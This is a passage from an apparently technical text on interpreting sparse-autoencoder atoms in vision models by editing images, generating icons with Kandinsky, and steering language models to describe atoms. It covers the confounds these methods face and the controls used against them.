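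A believable image can be more misleading than a broken one, which is easy to notice, and the adversarial part of the training loss favours believable images. Suppose an atom stands for a fanned tail, and most fanned tails in the decoder's training photographs are white. The decoder could then produce a white tail even when the edit adds only the fan. The viewer would name the atom after the colour, and the edit would not have separated the two co-occurring properties as intended.

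Encoding the new image again might not reveal this mistake. The image has both a fan and a white tail, so the atom would become more active whichever one it represents.

If a second decoder, trained on different photographs, also turned the tail white, the color change would be less likely to be caused by the first decoder alone. A simpler check, which needs no decoder, is to whiten the tail in a real photograph with ordinary editing software, leave its shape unchanged, and measure the atom's activation. The artificial pairs of birds with solid and striped breasts, described earlier, follow the same principle. Researchers could use RecSAEI edits to choose which pairs to make.

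### Edits through an image generator

Two years before RecSAEI, Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, used Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that can generate an image from a CLIP vector, to make edited images for atoms of CLIP. Daujotas trained an SAE on one CLIP vector from each of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. About 58,000 of its 163,840 atoms were active for at least one photograph. As in RecSAEI, the edit keeps the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reproduce, because images generated without it looked worse.

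To make atoms easy to compare, Daujotas applied each one to the same template image and called the result an icon. One icon shows the subject being held, another shows it as an American robin, and a third shows three of something. The method works well for number, which a heatmap cannot mark. A person rated 88 per cent of 200 randomly chosen icons as clearly showing the atom's effect.

That percentage measures how visible the effect is, not whether the atom responds to it in photographs. The icons also use an activation 7.5 times the maximum in the data, far outside the atom's normal range. Even at this strength, some icons hardly differed from the template, and their atoms tended to represent things like text or faint compression artefacts. An unchanged icon can therefore mean that the generator cannot draw the property, even though the atom responds to something real.

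Kandinsky starts from a single vector for the whole image, so it must fill in the details. RecSAEI's decoder uses 256 tokens and can keep the rest of the bird mostly the same, which makes a small change much easier to attribute to the edit. Gu and colleagues also argue that a diffusion model's repeated denoising steps make it less certain that the picture faithfully shows the atom. However, a generator such as Kandinsky can change the whole subject of an image, so it is better suited than edits to a few patches for showing atoms for abstract concepts such as number.

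Daujotas also gave the icons and exemplars to Gemini, a language model, and asked it to name the atoms. A reviewer rated 63 per cent of 200 names as good or great.

### Describing the effect in words

If the vision model is already connected to a language model, a blank image can replace the picture. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) studied the image encoders of two such systems, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They gave each encoder a plain white image, added an atom's direction to the tokens at every position, and asked the language model to describe the highlighted element. This method requires no exemplars and only one image per atom.

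They tested each description by generating images from it with Stable Diffusion and measuring whether those images activated the atom. For a middle layer of Gemma 3, the images activated the atom more than a random ImageNet photograph did in 67.5 per cent of comparisons. Descriptions based on five exemplars with heatmaps reached 79.1 per cent. Combining the methods, by showing the language model the exemplars while adding the atom's direction to their tokens, gave the best result, 83.8 per cent. As in the bird benchmark, the intervention was more useful when added to real images than when used in place of them.

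Steering helped most where exemplars had a misleading subject. For one atom, the exemplars led to a description of a bird on a branch among blossoms, while steering led to a description of dense, thin branches with dark berries. The researchers examined the 300 atoms for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. In InternVL3, exemplars with heatmaps led the language model to describe an animal for 125 atoms where steering had led it to describe the background. Because these atoms were selected for disagreement, the mistake must be less common in the whole dictionary. A much simpler remedy than steering is to black out the inactive patches instead of colouring the active ones, which reduced the number from 125 to 19.

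A language model can add content, just as an image decoder can. Ferrando and colleagues checked for this by steering with random directions of the same length. The resulting descriptions scored 43.9 per cent, no better than chance, while those for real atoms in the same sample scored 69.1 per cent, so the descriptions depend on the atom. They also gave the models the white image without steering. The two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a blank white space, but the largest, which had produced the best descriptions of atoms, described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". If an atom's effect were too weak to change that answer, a reader could mistake it for a bird atom.
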